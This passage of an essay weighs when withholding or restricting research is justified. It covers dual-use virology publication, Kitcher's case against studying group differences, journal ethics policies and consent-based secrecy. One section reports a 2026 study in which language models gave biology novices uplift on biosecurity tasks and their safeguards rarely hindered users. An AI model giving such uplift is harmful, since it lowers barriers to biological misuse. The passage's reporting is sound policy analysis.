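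If the added chance is ten times smaller, at 1 in a million, expected deaths fall to 1 a year, and publishing saves a net 3 lives a year. Expected deaths equal lives saved at 1 in 250,000. Probably no expert could tell these probabilities apart, and experience would not help much. Even at the higher risk, there is about a 99.9 per cent chance that a century would pass without the attack. Publishing would then have saved 400 lives and would look like the right decision, even if it had been a bad gamble.

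Publishing the conclusion without the details changes the comparison. Suppose that this would still save 3 lives a year, and that leaving out the details would cut the added chance of an attack by nine-tenths.

| Option | Lives saved a year | Net lives a year if full publication adds a 1 in 100,000 risk | Net lives a year if full publication adds a 1 in 1,000,000 risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | 4 | −6 | +3 |
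| Publish in part | 3 | +2 | +2.9 |
| Do not publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Partial publication is the best choice at the higher risk and almost as good as full publication at the lower one, so researchers who cannot tell which risk they face lose little by choosing it. But this depends on how much of the benefit remains once the details are removed. If doctors need the details as much as an attacker does, and the conclusion alone saves only one life every two years, partial publication at the higher risk comes out at −0.5, slightly worse than publishing nothing. This may have been true of the H5N1 papers, since anyone monitoring wild birds for the dangerous mutations would have needed the list of them.

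Delaying publication can also help. If a vaccine due in two years would reduce the toll of an attack to 100,000, waiting until then to publish would result in 8 deaths but avoid 20 expected deaths. After that, full publication would save a net 3 lives a year.

In *The Ethics of Gain-of-Function Studies*, Resnik made up a similar comparison for an H5N1 study. He assumes that publishing has a one in four chance of saving 4,000 lives, a one in four chance of killing 8 people through accidental contamination, and a small chance of killing 10,000 through misuse. He gets a net 988 lives saved for full publication, 398 for redacted publication and 0 for not publishing. His slide gives the chance of misuse after full publication as 1 in 10,000 but calculates with 1 in 1,000. The slip makes little difference, because with his other numbers that chance would have to exceed 6 per cent for redaction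 to save more lives on net.

The assumed death toll matters far more. Some critics of the H5N1 papers feared a weapon that could kill millions. If misuse killed 10 million people instead of 10,000, then by Resnik's calculation full publication would lead to a net loss of 9,002 lives and redaction to a net loss of 601, so the best choice would be to publish nothing. Resnik warned that estimates of the chance of misuse could be wrong by orders of magnitude, and he did not present his figures as a guide to policy.

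### Could tiny risks forbid almost everything?

A problem with weighing risks by expected value is that even a minute chance of a large enough disaster outweighs an ordinary benefit. If an attack that would kill a billion people has a 1 in 100 million chance of happening each year, it accounts for 10 expected deaths a year. Someone looking for dangers could probably describe a scenario that likely for most microbiology papers. Lewis and colleagues note that even research on how a common drug works could help someone adapt a pathogen to resist it.

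Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is even more restrictive because it ignores probabilities. Resnik points out that it would have stopped him from flying to Washington, since the plane might crash. *Gain-of-Function Research* gives an invented H5N1 case in which doing the research leads to 9.66 million expected deaths and not doing it leads to 10 million, but the research brings a 6 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 2.5 billion. Expected value favours the research, but maximin rules it out because of the possible pandemic. Many people would want a rule somewhere in between. For example, few would accept a bet that pays $20,001 on five faces of a die and costs them $100,000 on the sixth, although they would gain 83 cents on average.

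Supporters of withholding can reply that remote benefits should count as well as remote harms. A paper that might help someone kill a billion people might also lead to a vaccine that saves as many. If there is no reason to think either more likely, the two roughly cancel, and the decision depends on the ordinary benefits. Withholding a finding is then justified only if there is some specific reason to believe it helps attackers more than defenders. Resnik similarly limits precaution to risks that are both serious and plausible, and he requires some evidence that the harm could occur, to exclude "crazy nightmare scenarios".

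Lewis and colleagues ask how much a finding adds to what is already widely available, and whether attackers would struggle to discover it themselves. They apply these questions to a 2001 paper in which Australian scientists reported that an altered mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. A similar change to smallpox might defeat the human vaccine and cause a catastrophe that threatens civilisation, so they think publishing the paper required a stronger justification. By contrast, the botulinum strain found in California could at worst have become a new weapon of terror, because even very lethal toxins are hard to distribute widely.

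These tests exclude many far-fetched fears, but someone still has to decide what counts as plausible. The researcher Gaymon Bennett, replying to Resnik, observed that nobody can calculate the odds of an event that has never happened. He wanted other ways of reasoning about future dangers and a working system for redaction.

### Precaution against withholding

Precaution can also count against withholding. *Gain-of-Function Research* sets out Cass Sunstein's argument that a strong precautionary principle, which forbids any action that might do serious harm, is incoherent because refusing to act might do serious harm too. Releasing genetically modified crops might damage the environment, for instance, but banning them might allow famines that the crops would have prevented. Similarly, in flu research, publishing the mutations might help an attacker, but withholding them might let a natural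 pandemic strain go unnoticed.

Withholding the botulinum toxin's sequence limited how many groups could look for an antitoxin, and Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can make it harder to find out how dangerous something is. The Australian government accepted a related argument that the mousepox paper should be published because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what they could create.

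Resnik's precautionary principle largely avoids Sunstein's objection. It calls for reasonable measures against a risk, and a measure is reasonable only if it is proportionate, balances the competing values and is effective. Withholding findings must also meet this test, and a redaction that anyone could undo with a Freedom of Information request would fail it. But the principle settles few hard cases because, as Resnik acknowledges, balancing the values requires a value judgement.

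Bostrom raises another cost, which he calls a norm hazard. Norms of truth-seeking and truthful reporting are fragile, and people may weaken them each time they make a convenient exception. He suggests this is perhaps the strongest reason for uncompromising openness, and he notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it. The worry about norms is a stronger argument against broad or frequent exceptions than against an occasional decision to leave out a sequence.

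### Result and recipe in a 2026 study

Partial publication works best when the people who could reduce a danger need only the result, but an attacker would need the method. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) has findings of this kind. The study tested whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, help people with little biology experience do computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Some participants could use several leading models from 2025, while others had only the internet.

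Access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent across eight sets of tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. On three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. Nearly 90 per cent of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. The study had only 57 participants and involved no laboratory work, so it does not show that a novice could make a weapon.

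Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their paper creates an attention hazard, because it reveals that people once held back by a lack of expertise can now get it from a general-purpose model. They published it anyway, arguing that concealing the evidence would obscure a fast-changing risk and impede work on governance, training and access controls. They reported aggregated results and left out operational or instructional detail that could help with misuse. A government can use these results to decide whether to demand stronger safeguards without seeing the participants' answers. The results would be of little use to someone planning an attack, who would learn much more from correct answers.

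Leaving out the answers did not remove all of the hazard, because readers still learn that the models help novices, which sets of tasks they help with most, and that the safeguards seldom hindered novices. But the general idea was not new, because Anthropic, an AI company, had already reported trials in which its models helped novices with tasks related to acquiring bioweapons. The paper gave regulators better evidence than those trials, which had tested one company's models on very few people. Publishing the totals therefore looks like the right decision, even to someone who would have redacted the H5N1 papers. One drawback is that other scientists cannot repeat the whole study, because some of the question sets are private.

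Redactions may also have to remove more than they once did. Zhang and colleagues think that language models may be lowering one of the main barriers to biological weapons, the specialised training and practical know-how that papers rarely spell out. If they are right, jargon is less likely to keep amateurs from understanding a paper, and removing only the most explicit instructions will give less protection than it would have in 2012.

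## The case against research that harms disadvantaged groups

Partial publication does little to prevent group harm, because the journal would still print the harmful conclusion. People who worry about group harm therefore tend to ask whether scientists should study certain questions at all, such as whether women are by nature less suited to demanding careers or whether some racial groups are innately less intelligent than others.

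The most prominent argument for leaving such questions alone comes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who published it as an article in 1997 and later as a chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He argues that under certain conditions the people the research is about can only expect to lose by it. He does not assume that the researchers are malicious or that their conclusions must be false.

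### Kitcher's argument

The argument has seven steps:

1. Members of a disadvantaged group live much worse lives than other people in their society, partly because most people used to believe that the group was naturally inferior. Few now admit to this belief in public, but traces of it remain.
2. If people think that new research supports the old belief, the belief will regain ground and the group's lives will get worse. If they think the research refutes it, almost nothing will improve. This is the political asymmetry.
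3. People will give the belief more credit than the evidence warrants. This is the epistemic asymmetry.
4. The evidence will probably be indecisive, so a careful reader would think the belief about as likely to be false as true. Most people will treat the same evidence as near proof.
5. The group can therefore expect to lose from the research.
6. People ought not to do things that they can expect to make the worst-off still worse off.
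7. Scientists therefore ought to refrain from the research.

In support of the political asymmetry, Kitcher predicts that politicians would cut programmes that seemed to go against human nature, and that members of the disadvantaged group would lose self-respect or feel alienated. He also says that books defending natural inequality usually outsell the replies, and that refuting them does not greatly increase enthusiasm for equalising opportunity. He admits that his case is only preliminary and that proving it would take a lot of detailed sociological work.

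He is more confident about the epistemic asymmetry. He sees the same cycle from nineteenth-century skull measurers to modern work on heritability: people accept a claim about natural inequality, painstaking work shows that the evidence does not support it, and after a period of agnosticism a new version appears. This history is good evidence that sincere scientists have over-read weak data, but weaker evidence about how the public would read a present-day study whose own authors called it inconclusive.

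### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a study asks whether a group is naturally worse at some job. The table gives made-up chances for three results, and the effect of each on the group's well-being.

| Result | Chance | Effect on the group | Chance × effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear support for the prejudice | 20% | −10 | −2.0 |
| Clear refutation | 40% | +2 | +0.8 |
| Ambiguous, but the public reads it as support | 40% | −6 | −2.4 |
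| Total | 100% | | −3.6 |

The group can expect to lose 3.6 units, even though the study is twice as likely to refute the prejudice as to support it. If the public read ambiguous results correctly, so that those results changed nothing, the expected loss would fall to 1.2. If instead a refutation were worth 5 rather than 2, the expected loss would fall to 2.4. In this example, it would take both changes to bring the expected loss to 0.

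Kitcher's rule has two versions, which give different verdicts on a study whose total expected value for the underprivileged is 0. Hicks quotes the 1997 version in a forthcoming paper, *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*. Under that version, scientists should pursue research only if its expected value for the underprivileged is positive, which would rule the study out. The 2001 version forbids only research that can be expected to leave them worse off, so it would allow the study. The later version is easier to defend, since a great deal of harmless research does nothing for the worst-off.

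The calculation counts only the group's interests, and it assumes that nothing bad happens if scientists don't study the question. Several of Kitcher's critics dispute that assumption.

### Objections that Kitcher anticipated

Kitcher argues that a single exception need not weaken the general practice of free inquiry, just as people can have a firm practice of keeping promises and still break one when keeping it would clearly do more harm than good. Scientists could pursue any question except where the harm is clear, and give free inquiry the benefit of any doubt. But Kitcher concedes that the political asymmetry still needs sociological support, so someone who wants to study racial differences could claim that benefit of the doubt.

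Another objection is that the same argument would have stopped Galileo and Darwin, whose findings also upset people. Kitcher replies that Galileo and Darwin contradicted what nearly everyone in their societies believed, so people were biased against their findings. Someone who claims that races differ in innate intelligence contradicts what most academics and officials say in public but agrees with what many people privately suspect, so the bias favours the claim.

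Kitcher also considers the view that scientists have a duty or a right to seek the truth whatever the consequences. He thinks the duty to protect people whose lives already go badly is far less controversial than any duty to seek truth, and that it should take precedence when the research is unlikely to produce knowledge anyway. He also denies that there is a right to free inquiry where respecting it would unfairly burden the disadvantaged. He appeals to Mill, who valued free discussion because it helps people choose how to live. Racial abuse drives its targets out of discussion, and Kitcher thinks some research can limit people's choices in a similar way.

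### Does a legal ban follow?

Commentators disagree about what Kitcher concluded. According to *The Ethics of Inquiry and Engagement*, he thinks such research "should be prohibited". Mercer, in *Why Scholars Won’t Research Group Differences*, reports that Kitcher endorsed only the researcher's duty to refrain from such work, and could not decide whether universities should discourage it or governments should ban it. Victor (2013), in *Scientific Research and Human Rights*, says that Kitcher rejects bans but relies on the scientific community's own standards to dissuade people from doing the research.

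Kitcher's 2001 chapter opposes a ban more firmly than Mercer suggests. He calls a ban a "further, illegitimate, step" because it would make the prejudice worse. People would suspect officials of hiding an uncomfortable truth, and opponents of the ban could present themselves as Galileo's heirs. If a white child asked why nobody may study racial differences, a plausible-sounding answer would be that everyone knows what the research would show.

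Kitcher doubts that withdrawing public funds would work any better, and he worries that even writing about the harm, as he was doing, might backfire. He also expects little from scientists' consciences, because the people most attracted to the subject will deny that its history is as bad as he says or insist that new methods have solved the old problems. Nobody should enforce the moral duty he describes, and the people it most concerns are unlikely to accept it. He ends by asking when open debate works well, what makes it fail and how to repair it.

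### Attacks on the premises

Mercer, also a philosopher, thinks Kitcher overestimates how much beliefs about groups affect the way people treat one another. Someone who believes that two groups differ on average can still judge each person individually, and Mercer thinks most people care more about fairness than about averages. This may be true of how people treat a colleague or a neighbour, though Mercer offers little evidence. It is less convincing about politics, because a legislator deciding whether to fund a training scheme for a minority never meets most of the people affected and is likely to think in averages.

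Other critics object that Kitcher's approach makes equality depend on the facts. They argue that equal rights are a moral commitment, and that anyone who treats a finding as a threat to equality implies that the finding would justify discrimination if it were true. Similarly, Victor argues that if alcoholism turned out to be genetic, that would be no reason to cut support for alcoholics and might be a reason to increase it. But Kitcher can accept all of this, because his premise is a prediction about how people will react to a finding, and they may react badly even if the finding doesn't justify it.

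The prediction of harm needs testing. Critics point out that nobody has shown that discussing group differences does more harm than good, and that silence can also do harm. A doctor who ignores differences in how patients of different ancestry respond to a drug may treat some of them badly. Kitcher's conditions would not cover that case, since the research does not bear on whether anyone is fit for a social role. But the case suggests that a vague taboo on group differences could do more harm than his precise conditions.

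The psychologist Stephen Ceci questioned whether refutations achieve so little. Writing in Cato Unbound (2007), he argued that James Flynn, who showed that IQ scores had risen over generations, could make progress against race scientists only because they had published their claims. Ceci argued that if they had kept quiet for fear of disgrace, they would have continued to rely on the same assumptions in private. He noted that several of Flynn's former rivals had come to agree with Flynn on some points. This is evidence that refutation can change experts' minds, but Kitcher's claim was mainly about non-experts.

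Tezuka (2026) argues in *The Equality Paradox* that the assumption that all groups have equal average ability has itself caused racial discrimination in the United States, mostly against high-achieving groups accused of not having earned their success. If so, leaving the question unstudied can also do harm. But a student accused of undeserved success can usually answer with their own grades and test scores, without any research into why group averages differ. Kitcher would also give less weight to harm to a successful group, because his argument protects the worst-off.

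### What if someone else does the research?

Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin argued in 2007 that restraint could leave disadvantaged groups worse off. According to *Two Millian Arguments* (Eigi 2012), they argued that scientists who accept Kitcher's reasoning would leave the field, and those who remained would include people who think existing inequalities are fair. Talisse and Aikin added that a duty to drop topics would make long projects hard to plan, because nobody can foresee where research will lead. They preferred norms for how scientists communicate controversial findings.

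Suppose, in the invented example, that a careless team may do the study if careful scientists don't. The careless team would report clear support 60 per cent of the time, a refutation 10 per cent and an ambiguous result 30 per cent. The group's expected loss would be 7.6 from that study, compared with 3.6 from the careful one. If doing the careful study would prevent the careless one, careful scientists should go ahead whenever the chance of being replaced is above about 47 per cent. If the careless team would publish anyway, the careful study might only add to the harm.

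Kitcher answered that in some cases nobody would take up the abandoned work, and that in others conscientious scientists could expose the flaws in biased research. The second point seems right, because scientists can criticise old studies without conducting new ones. But critics sometimes need new data, and Kitcher's argument as stated would discourage them from collecting it.

### Criticism as a remedy

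Eigi thinks better criticism can solve Kitcher's problem without restricting anyone. She draws on the philosopher Helen Longino, who argues that data support a hypothesis only given certain background assumptions. A researcher might assume, for instance, that a gap in achievement between men and women reflects their biology. People who share an assumption tend not to notice it, so a scientific community needs members with different perspectives to point it out.

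Longino holds that a community that produces knowledge must have public venues for criticism, shared standards for judging it, a record of changing its views in response, and equal intellectual authority among its members. Eigi argues that if the scientists in a field ignore good criticism, as Kitcher thinks many sociobiologists have, others can refuse to count their claims as knowledge, and that this requires no official body. She illustrates the remedy with an example from Kitcher. When most primatologists were men, they concentrated on aggression between male animals, and women who joined the field noticed a wider range of behaviour.

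But diversity works slowly, and people may be harmed in the meantime. The philosopher Janet Kourany doubts how much it can achieve while a privileged group still selects and trains most scientists. Eigi accepts that success may be partial and slow, but points out that women's entry into some fields did displace biased research. A more serious difficulty is that Longino's requirements apply to scientists, and the public may go on believing what scientists have rejected. The online popularity of the papers on American children's data suggests this.

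Hicks objects to this solution for other reasons. It would take a lot of time and specialist knowledge to establish whether hereditarians, who attribute racial disparities to innate biological differences, have ignored their critics, and hereditarians accuse their critics of the same thing. Longino also wants communities to cultivate dissenting views, which seems to require cultivating racist scientists too. Hicks's main objection to racist research is moral, and it would stand even if the researchers answered every critic.

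Hicks wants scientists to marginalise such work because it undermines people's standing as social equals and gives violent movements ideological cover and recruiting material. Hicks admits that this appeals to a controversial value, but replies that avoiding controversial values is also a controversial policy. This is a reasonable defence of letting moral values into science, but it is less helpful when a researcher who shares Hicks's values finds an unwelcome result by accident, since the result could still help a violent movement.

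### The case for explicit limits

Victor argues that Kitcher's objection to bans applies equally to discouragement. If people would take a ban as proof that scientists are hiding something, they could say the same about a professional guideline or the disapproval of colleagues. Since both provoke suspicion, Victor leans towards explicit restrictions, which at least give vulnerable groups some protection. Kitcher had already conceded the point about public discouragement, so the criticism mostly applies to a position he does not defend in his 2001 chapter. Victor's conclusion also depends on bans provoking about as much suspicion as guidelines. A ban may well provoke more, because its opponents can point to a law and the people it punishes.

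Victor suggests Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, as a model. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer's rule can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if the employer meant no harm. The employer can defend the rule as a business necessity, as a fire service might defend a lifting test. Victor argues that scientists are gatekeepers, as employers are, and should have similar obligations.

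These obligations would vary with the foreseeable harm. In 2013 newspapers reported a study that linked men's testicle size to how involved they were in childcare. Victor thinks the researchers had a duty to present such data carefully and to respond if the media misreported it, because readers could take it to mean that childcare is unmanly. Victor is much more critical of the psychologists J. Philippe Rushton and Arthur Jensen, who argued that equal-opportunity programmes had failed to close gaps between racial groups because of genetic differences. In their case, Victor would consider legal redress for the people affected. Rushton's institute had received almost $500,000 from the Pioneer Fund, a private foundation, so cutting off public money would not have stopped the work.

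In *Should Some Knowledge Be Forbidden?* (2016), Kourany also calls for tighter restrictions on research into cognitive differences by race and sex. As Hicks summarises the argument, society already protects other people's rights by limiting researchers' freedom, through ethics review, rules requiring clinical trials to include women and minority men, and restrictions on gain-of-function research. Kourany argues that the right to equality justifies limits on research into cognitive differences too, and has proposed a national advisory board for social research.

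The three precedents show that freedom of research is not absolute, but none is a close match. Ethics review mainly protects the people who take part in a study. The rules on clinical trials require researchers to collect more data about women and minorities, partly so that doctors can give these patients the right doses. Gain-of-function research could kill people through an accident or an attack, even if no one changed their mind about a group. Part of Kourany's evidence of harm comes from experiments on stereotype threat, in which women did worse on mathematics tests after being reminded of claims about their sex. Psychologists dispute how reliable that effect is.

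### Asking for stronger evidence

A milder proposal would let scientists study any question but demand stronger evidence for claims that could do harm. Kitcher defended this in 1985, well before he argued for restraint. His example was a drug company, which rightly wants more evidence of safety when a mistake could be dangerous.

Decision theory gives a simple version of the rule. If wrongly accepting a claim would do as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, one should accept the claim when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be true. If wrongly accepting it would do nine times as much harm, the threshold rises to 90 per cent, and at 99 times, to 99 per cent.

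Sesardić (1992), in *Science and Politics*, objects that this confuses believing a theory with acting on it. Consequences matter to a drug company because it is deciding what to sell, but a scientist is deciding what is true, and a theory's social effects are not evidence for or against it. Sesardić compares the proposal to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because of what they stand to gain. Most philosophers reject that as a reason for belief, and Sesardić sees no reason to treat science differently.

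This is a good objection to letting politics decide what scientists believe, but publishing and funding are actions, and an editor can think a claim is probably true and still want another study before printing it. Sesardić's other objection, that supporters of higher standards never say how steeply the threshold should rise, applies to editors too. A steep enough rise would amount to a ban. The psychologist Lee Cronbach feared that a scientist with a disturbing hypothesis would have to work on it in secret until the case was solid, which he thought was as hostile to unorthodox ideas as an embargo.

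Sesardić also cites Ceci's experiment on the inconsistency of ethics boards as an example of variable standards. But those boards were told to ignore political implications, so the experiment shows what happens when people apply different standards covertly. A journal that announced a higher threshold in advance and applied it to every claim about a given trait would be easier to check.

Hicks would raise the burden of proof for funding, publication, conference places and awards in proportion to the foreseeable harm. The burden might be lower for research meant to test anti-racist theories, which the philosopher Kathleen Okruhlik has recommended as a response to hereditarian work. But if studies from one side face an easier test, readers will have good reason to discount their findings, which would weaken the refutations that disadvantaged groups need.

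Even some strong defenders of free inquiry accept a stricter standard for such research. Hicks describes a 2023 consensus report by Meyer and co-authors, who included both proponents and critics of behavioural genetics. They agreed that, without a compelling justification, nobody should conduct, fund or publish genetic studies that compare racial or ethnic groups on sensitive traits such as intelligence, and that no current method could give valid results for such complex traits. They disagreed about what would count as a compelling justification if the methods improved. Some thought scientific validity would be enough, others also wanted the benefits to outweigh the risks, and some doubted any study would ever qualify.

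That agreement supports Kitcher's fourth step better than his own survey of history does, because it includes people who generally favour the research. It also gives scientists a reason to hold off that doesn't depend on predicting public behaviour, because a study that cannot answer its question is rarely worth doing. But a high standard for positive claims does not fully solve Kitcher's problem. In the invented example, the largest part of the loss comes from ambiguous results, which an honest author would report as ambiguous and the public would misread anyway. To prevent that, journals would have to refuse inconclusive papers too, and readers would then lose the evidence that the question is still open.

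### How journals have responded

In 2020 *Nature Communications* published a paper by researchers at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus, who claimed that female students and scientists did better with male mentors. Critics called it sexist, and the journal retracted it. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *High sensitivity*, the stated reason was that the researchers had studied pairs of senior and junior co-authors, and writing a paper with someone is not the same as mentoring them. The researchers accepted the retraction and apologised, adding that many women had been extremely influential in their own careers.

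Clark and colleagues do not count a retraction for bad methods as censorship, and this flaw was serious. The case gives some support to both Kitcher and Eigi. The authors and reviewers accepted a conclusion about women that the data could not support, and open criticism then corrected it. Nobody can know whether a paper that praised female mentors but had the same flaw would have drawn the same scrutiny.

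In addition to addressing the flaw, the journal's editors announced a review of their policies on sensitive topics. They said they wanted to hear from groups affected by the findings and to consider potential harm in peer review. Clark and colleagues objected that such policies give editors "vast leeway to censor high-quality research that offends their own moral sensibilities".

*Nature Human Behaviour* adopted broader guidance in August 2022 with the editorial *Science must respect the dignity and rights of all humans*. Horizons' *More ethics in human research* reports that the editors did so because the main ethics codes, such as the Helsinki Declaration of 1964 and the Belmont Report of 1979, generally do not cover people who took no part in a study but could be harmed by its conclusions. According to Academica's summary, the editors asked authors, reviewers and editors to consider such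 harms together, reduce the risk of misuse and use respectful language. Authors who use race or ethnicity as a variable must also justify it.

Most of the controversy was about the grounds for rejection. Editors may reject, amend or even retract a paper if they think it undermines the dignity or rights of a group, assumes that one group is superior to another simply because of a social characteristic, or "promotes privileged, exclusionary perspectives". An article from FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, objected that a paper could break these rules even if its author was unbiased, its methods were sound and its conclusions were true.

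The editors promised to apply the guidance "cautiously and judiciously", to consult ethics experts and advocacy groups where necessary, and not to discourage research merely for being controversial. A critic in Quillette (2022) thought that asking ethicists whether to publish a paper was as unscientific as asking a religious scholar. That comparison is unfair to ethicists, who already help to judge whether experiments on people are acceptable. A more serious worry is the discretion the guidance gives editors. An editor can check fairly easily whether a paper includes hate speech, but two reasonable editors could disagree about whether a perspective is "exclusionary", and the author cannot know in advance which editor will handle the paper.

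The policy was still in place in March 2026, in Springer Nature's *Editorial Principles and Guidance*. The document first affirms that researchers should be free to pursue and communicate ideas without fear of censorship, then adds a duty to avoid preventable harm. In severe cases, it lets editors refuse a paper because of how others could reasonably perceive it.

Some academics want a much stricter test. In 2026 a group of them wrote an open letter about Nathan Cofnas, a hereditarian philosopher whose presence at Ghent University had caused a dispute. The letter, quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *The taboo idea you can’t discuss in academia* (2026), took no position on the data. Its signatories complained that statements against Cofnas had not engaged with his empirical claims, and argued that a university should close debate only as a last resort, to prevent "a clear threat of lasting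 substantial harm". An editor using that standard would have to identify the harm and show that it was likely to last, whereas under Springer Nature's wording a reasonable perception could be enough.

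## Consent as the line between censorship and legitimate limits

On a fourth view, a limit on research is censorship if it is imposed on researchers against their will, but not if they have agreed to it. A virologist who chooses to leave a sequence out of her paper is using her freedom, while an official who deletes it against her wishes is taking some of that freedom away.

Clark and colleagues instead define censorship by why someone blocks an idea. By their definition, a government laboratory that keeps a weapon design secret is censoring it even if every scientist there signed a secrecy agreement. The consent-based definition would not count this as censorship, because the scientists agreed to it. But it needs its own exception for quality, since few researchers consent to having their weak papers rejected. Both definitions allow that censorship can sometimes be right.

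A patient's signed consent to an operation counts for little if she did not know what it involved, had no real chance to refuse, or was signing for someone else. All three problems also occur in research.

### A researcher's own decision to hold back

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg postponed an experiment that would have put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a common gut bacterium. A colleague had asked him whether the altered bacteria might give people cancer. Berg could have gone ahead, and nobody threatened him, so this was restraint by consent. Some physicists also consented to restraint when they agreed to keep their fission results secret around the start of the Second World War.

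Other self-censorship is much less free. Suppose two psychologists drop the same study of sex differences. One has come to think that the result would mostly help people who want fewer women in engineering. The other still thinks the study is worth doing, but a senior colleague has warned her that she won't get tenure if she goes ahead. She agreed to drop it only under threat, so her consent was not freely given.

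One way to tell such cases apart is to ask whether the researcher would resume the study if the penalty disappeared. This is hard for an outsider to judge, because people who give way to a threat often find a respectable reason afterwards. *Censorship in the Sciences* (Crable, Jussim and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to a special issue of the Journal of Controversial Ideas, reports a large survey of American academics in which the main motives for self-censorship were fear of harm to their reputation and fear of losing their job. By this test, much academic self-censorship would therefore not count as consensual, although the survey covered teaching and online comments as well as research.

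Crable and colleagues also explain why nobody needs to make an explicit threat. Academics depend on one another for recommendation letters, grants and publication, so a young researcher can work out how an unpopular result might harm her career. But not every unwelcome consequence makes a choice unfree. A sharp rebuttal is an ordinary risk of publishing, and colleagues who decline to collaborate are using their own freedom. Losing a job over a conclusion does make the choice unfree. Many cases fall in between, and the consent-based view has no precise way to sort them.

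Even when a researcher freely decides not to publish, the people who would have read the paper have not consented. Mill thought that silencing an opinion robs everyone else, including later generations, and they lose just as much when the author chooses silence. Whether they have a complaint depends partly on who paid for the work. A poet who burns her poems wrongs nobody, but a scientist with a public grant has used other people's money, and sometimes their blood samples, to find an answer. The UN covenant that protects freedom of research also gives everyone a right to share in the benefits of science. So a researcher can waive only her own claim to publish. Her readers still have a claim to the result, and someone still has to show that withholding it does more good than harm.

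### Secrecy agreements

A signed contract is clearer evidence of consent. Frank Snepp joined the Central Intelligence Agency in 1968 and promised to publish nothing about it without its approval, even after he left. In 1977 he published a book about the agency's conduct in Vietnam without submitting it for review. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information. In Snepp v. United States (1980), the Supreme Court nevertheless ruled against him by six votes to three and gave the government his profits from the book.

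Snepp's consent looks strong, because he knew the terms, could have worked elsewhere and got a career in return. But the majority did not rely on consent alone, adding in a footnote that the agency could have imposed reasonable restrictions on its staff even without an express agreement. If that is right, Snepp's signature made the case easier to win, but the government's interest in secrecy might have been enough without it. The dissenters regarded the ruling as enforcing a prior restraint on a citizen's right to criticise his government. Snepp also could not have known in 1968 what he would want to write nine years later, and the agency he was criticising would have judged his manuscript.

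Company contracts show more clearly that a researcher's consent does not cover the people who would read the findings. In the late 1980s Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed to compare a company's thyroid drug with cheaper versions. Her contract barred her from publishing without the company's written consent. She found that the cheaper drugs worked just as well, and the company objected. In 1995 Dong withdrew her paper shortly before a leading medical journal was due to print it, and it did not appear until 1997. The patients who kept paying for the expensive drug had not consented to the restriction. If the researcher's consent is the only test, a company suppressing an unwelcome trial is judged the same way as a government keeping a weapon design secret.

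American cryptographers tried a looser arrangement. In the late 1970s, university researchers began publishing strong methods of encryption. Until then, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, had done most of the work on the subject. The government put a secrecy order on a patent application by one of the researchers, George Davida, then withdrew it after protests. The NSA also raised the idea of a law requiring review of cryptography papers before publication.

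In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, recommended a voluntary system instead. Authors would send manuscripts to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could publish without making them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

This arrangement is prior review with a right to refuse, so it comes close to what a defender of consent would want. But authors who agreed knew the agency might seek a law if they refused. That does not necessarily make their agreement worthless, since people often settle disputes because they fear a worse result in court, and such settlements are not generally treated as void. A warning that Congress may act is fair bargaining if Congress has the right to pass the law. If the courts would have struck the law down, the warning is closer to bullying.

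In a later case, an employer consented on a researcher's behalf. Xerox submitted a paper by one of its cryptographers, Ralph Merkle, to the NSA under the voluntary scheme. The agency asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, a large contractor that depended on the government for business, agreed. In 1989 a reviewer passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online. Gilmore had not agreed to the limit, and voluntary review binds only those who agree to it.

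### Conditions attached to research money

Most university scientists never sign a secrecy agreement, and American policy has long favoured this openness. Reagan's 1985 directive, NSDD-189, allows no restrictions on unclassified federally funded research except those in statutes. The policy helps protect consent, because a scientist who knows that a project is classified can turn it down before spending years on it.

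US export-control law requires a licence to send certain sensitive technology abroad or to share it with foreigners inside the United States. It exempts fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, but the National Academies explain that a project can lose this exemption if the researchers voluntarily accept restrictions on communicating their results.

Suppose a university laboratory works on a pathogen on the export control list, and one of its doctoral students is Brazilian. If the laboratory plans to publish everything, the student can generally work on the project without a licence. If the university gives a sponsor the right to veto publication, the student may need one. The university therefore has a good reason to refuse the veto even if it thinks the sponsor's worry about publication is justified. Researchers can often free unclassified results from export controls by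 posting them publicly online, however sensitive they are.

The rule protects scientists from sponsors who would secretly pay for their silence. But it also penalises the voluntary restraint that Kuhlau and Resnik recommend, and the burden can fall on a foreign student who had no part in the agreement. Two export-control lawyers warned the National Academies that stricter rules could make this worse by encouraging researchers to skip security reviews and rely on the exemption for public information.

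#### Ethics boards as licensing

The legal scholar Philip Hamburger argues in *The New Censorship* (2004) that funding conditions have already produced a system of censorship. He says ethics review boards amount to licensing, which the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press was meant to prevent. In seventeenth-century England, printers needed permission from an official licensor before they could publish. Professors at American universities today need permission from a board before studying people, even if they only ask about political opinions, which a journalist could do without permission.

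The government usually imposes this requirement indirectly, by making review boards a condition of its support for research. Universities then impose the boards on staff and students. Hamburger calls this a soft kind of censorship, which attracts little opposition because it works through cooperative institutions and appeals to people's moral sympathies. He accepts that research can injure people, and cites the Tuskegee study, which followed untreated syphilis in Black men who had been told they were getting free treatment. But he thinks the government could have dealt with such dangers without a licensing system.

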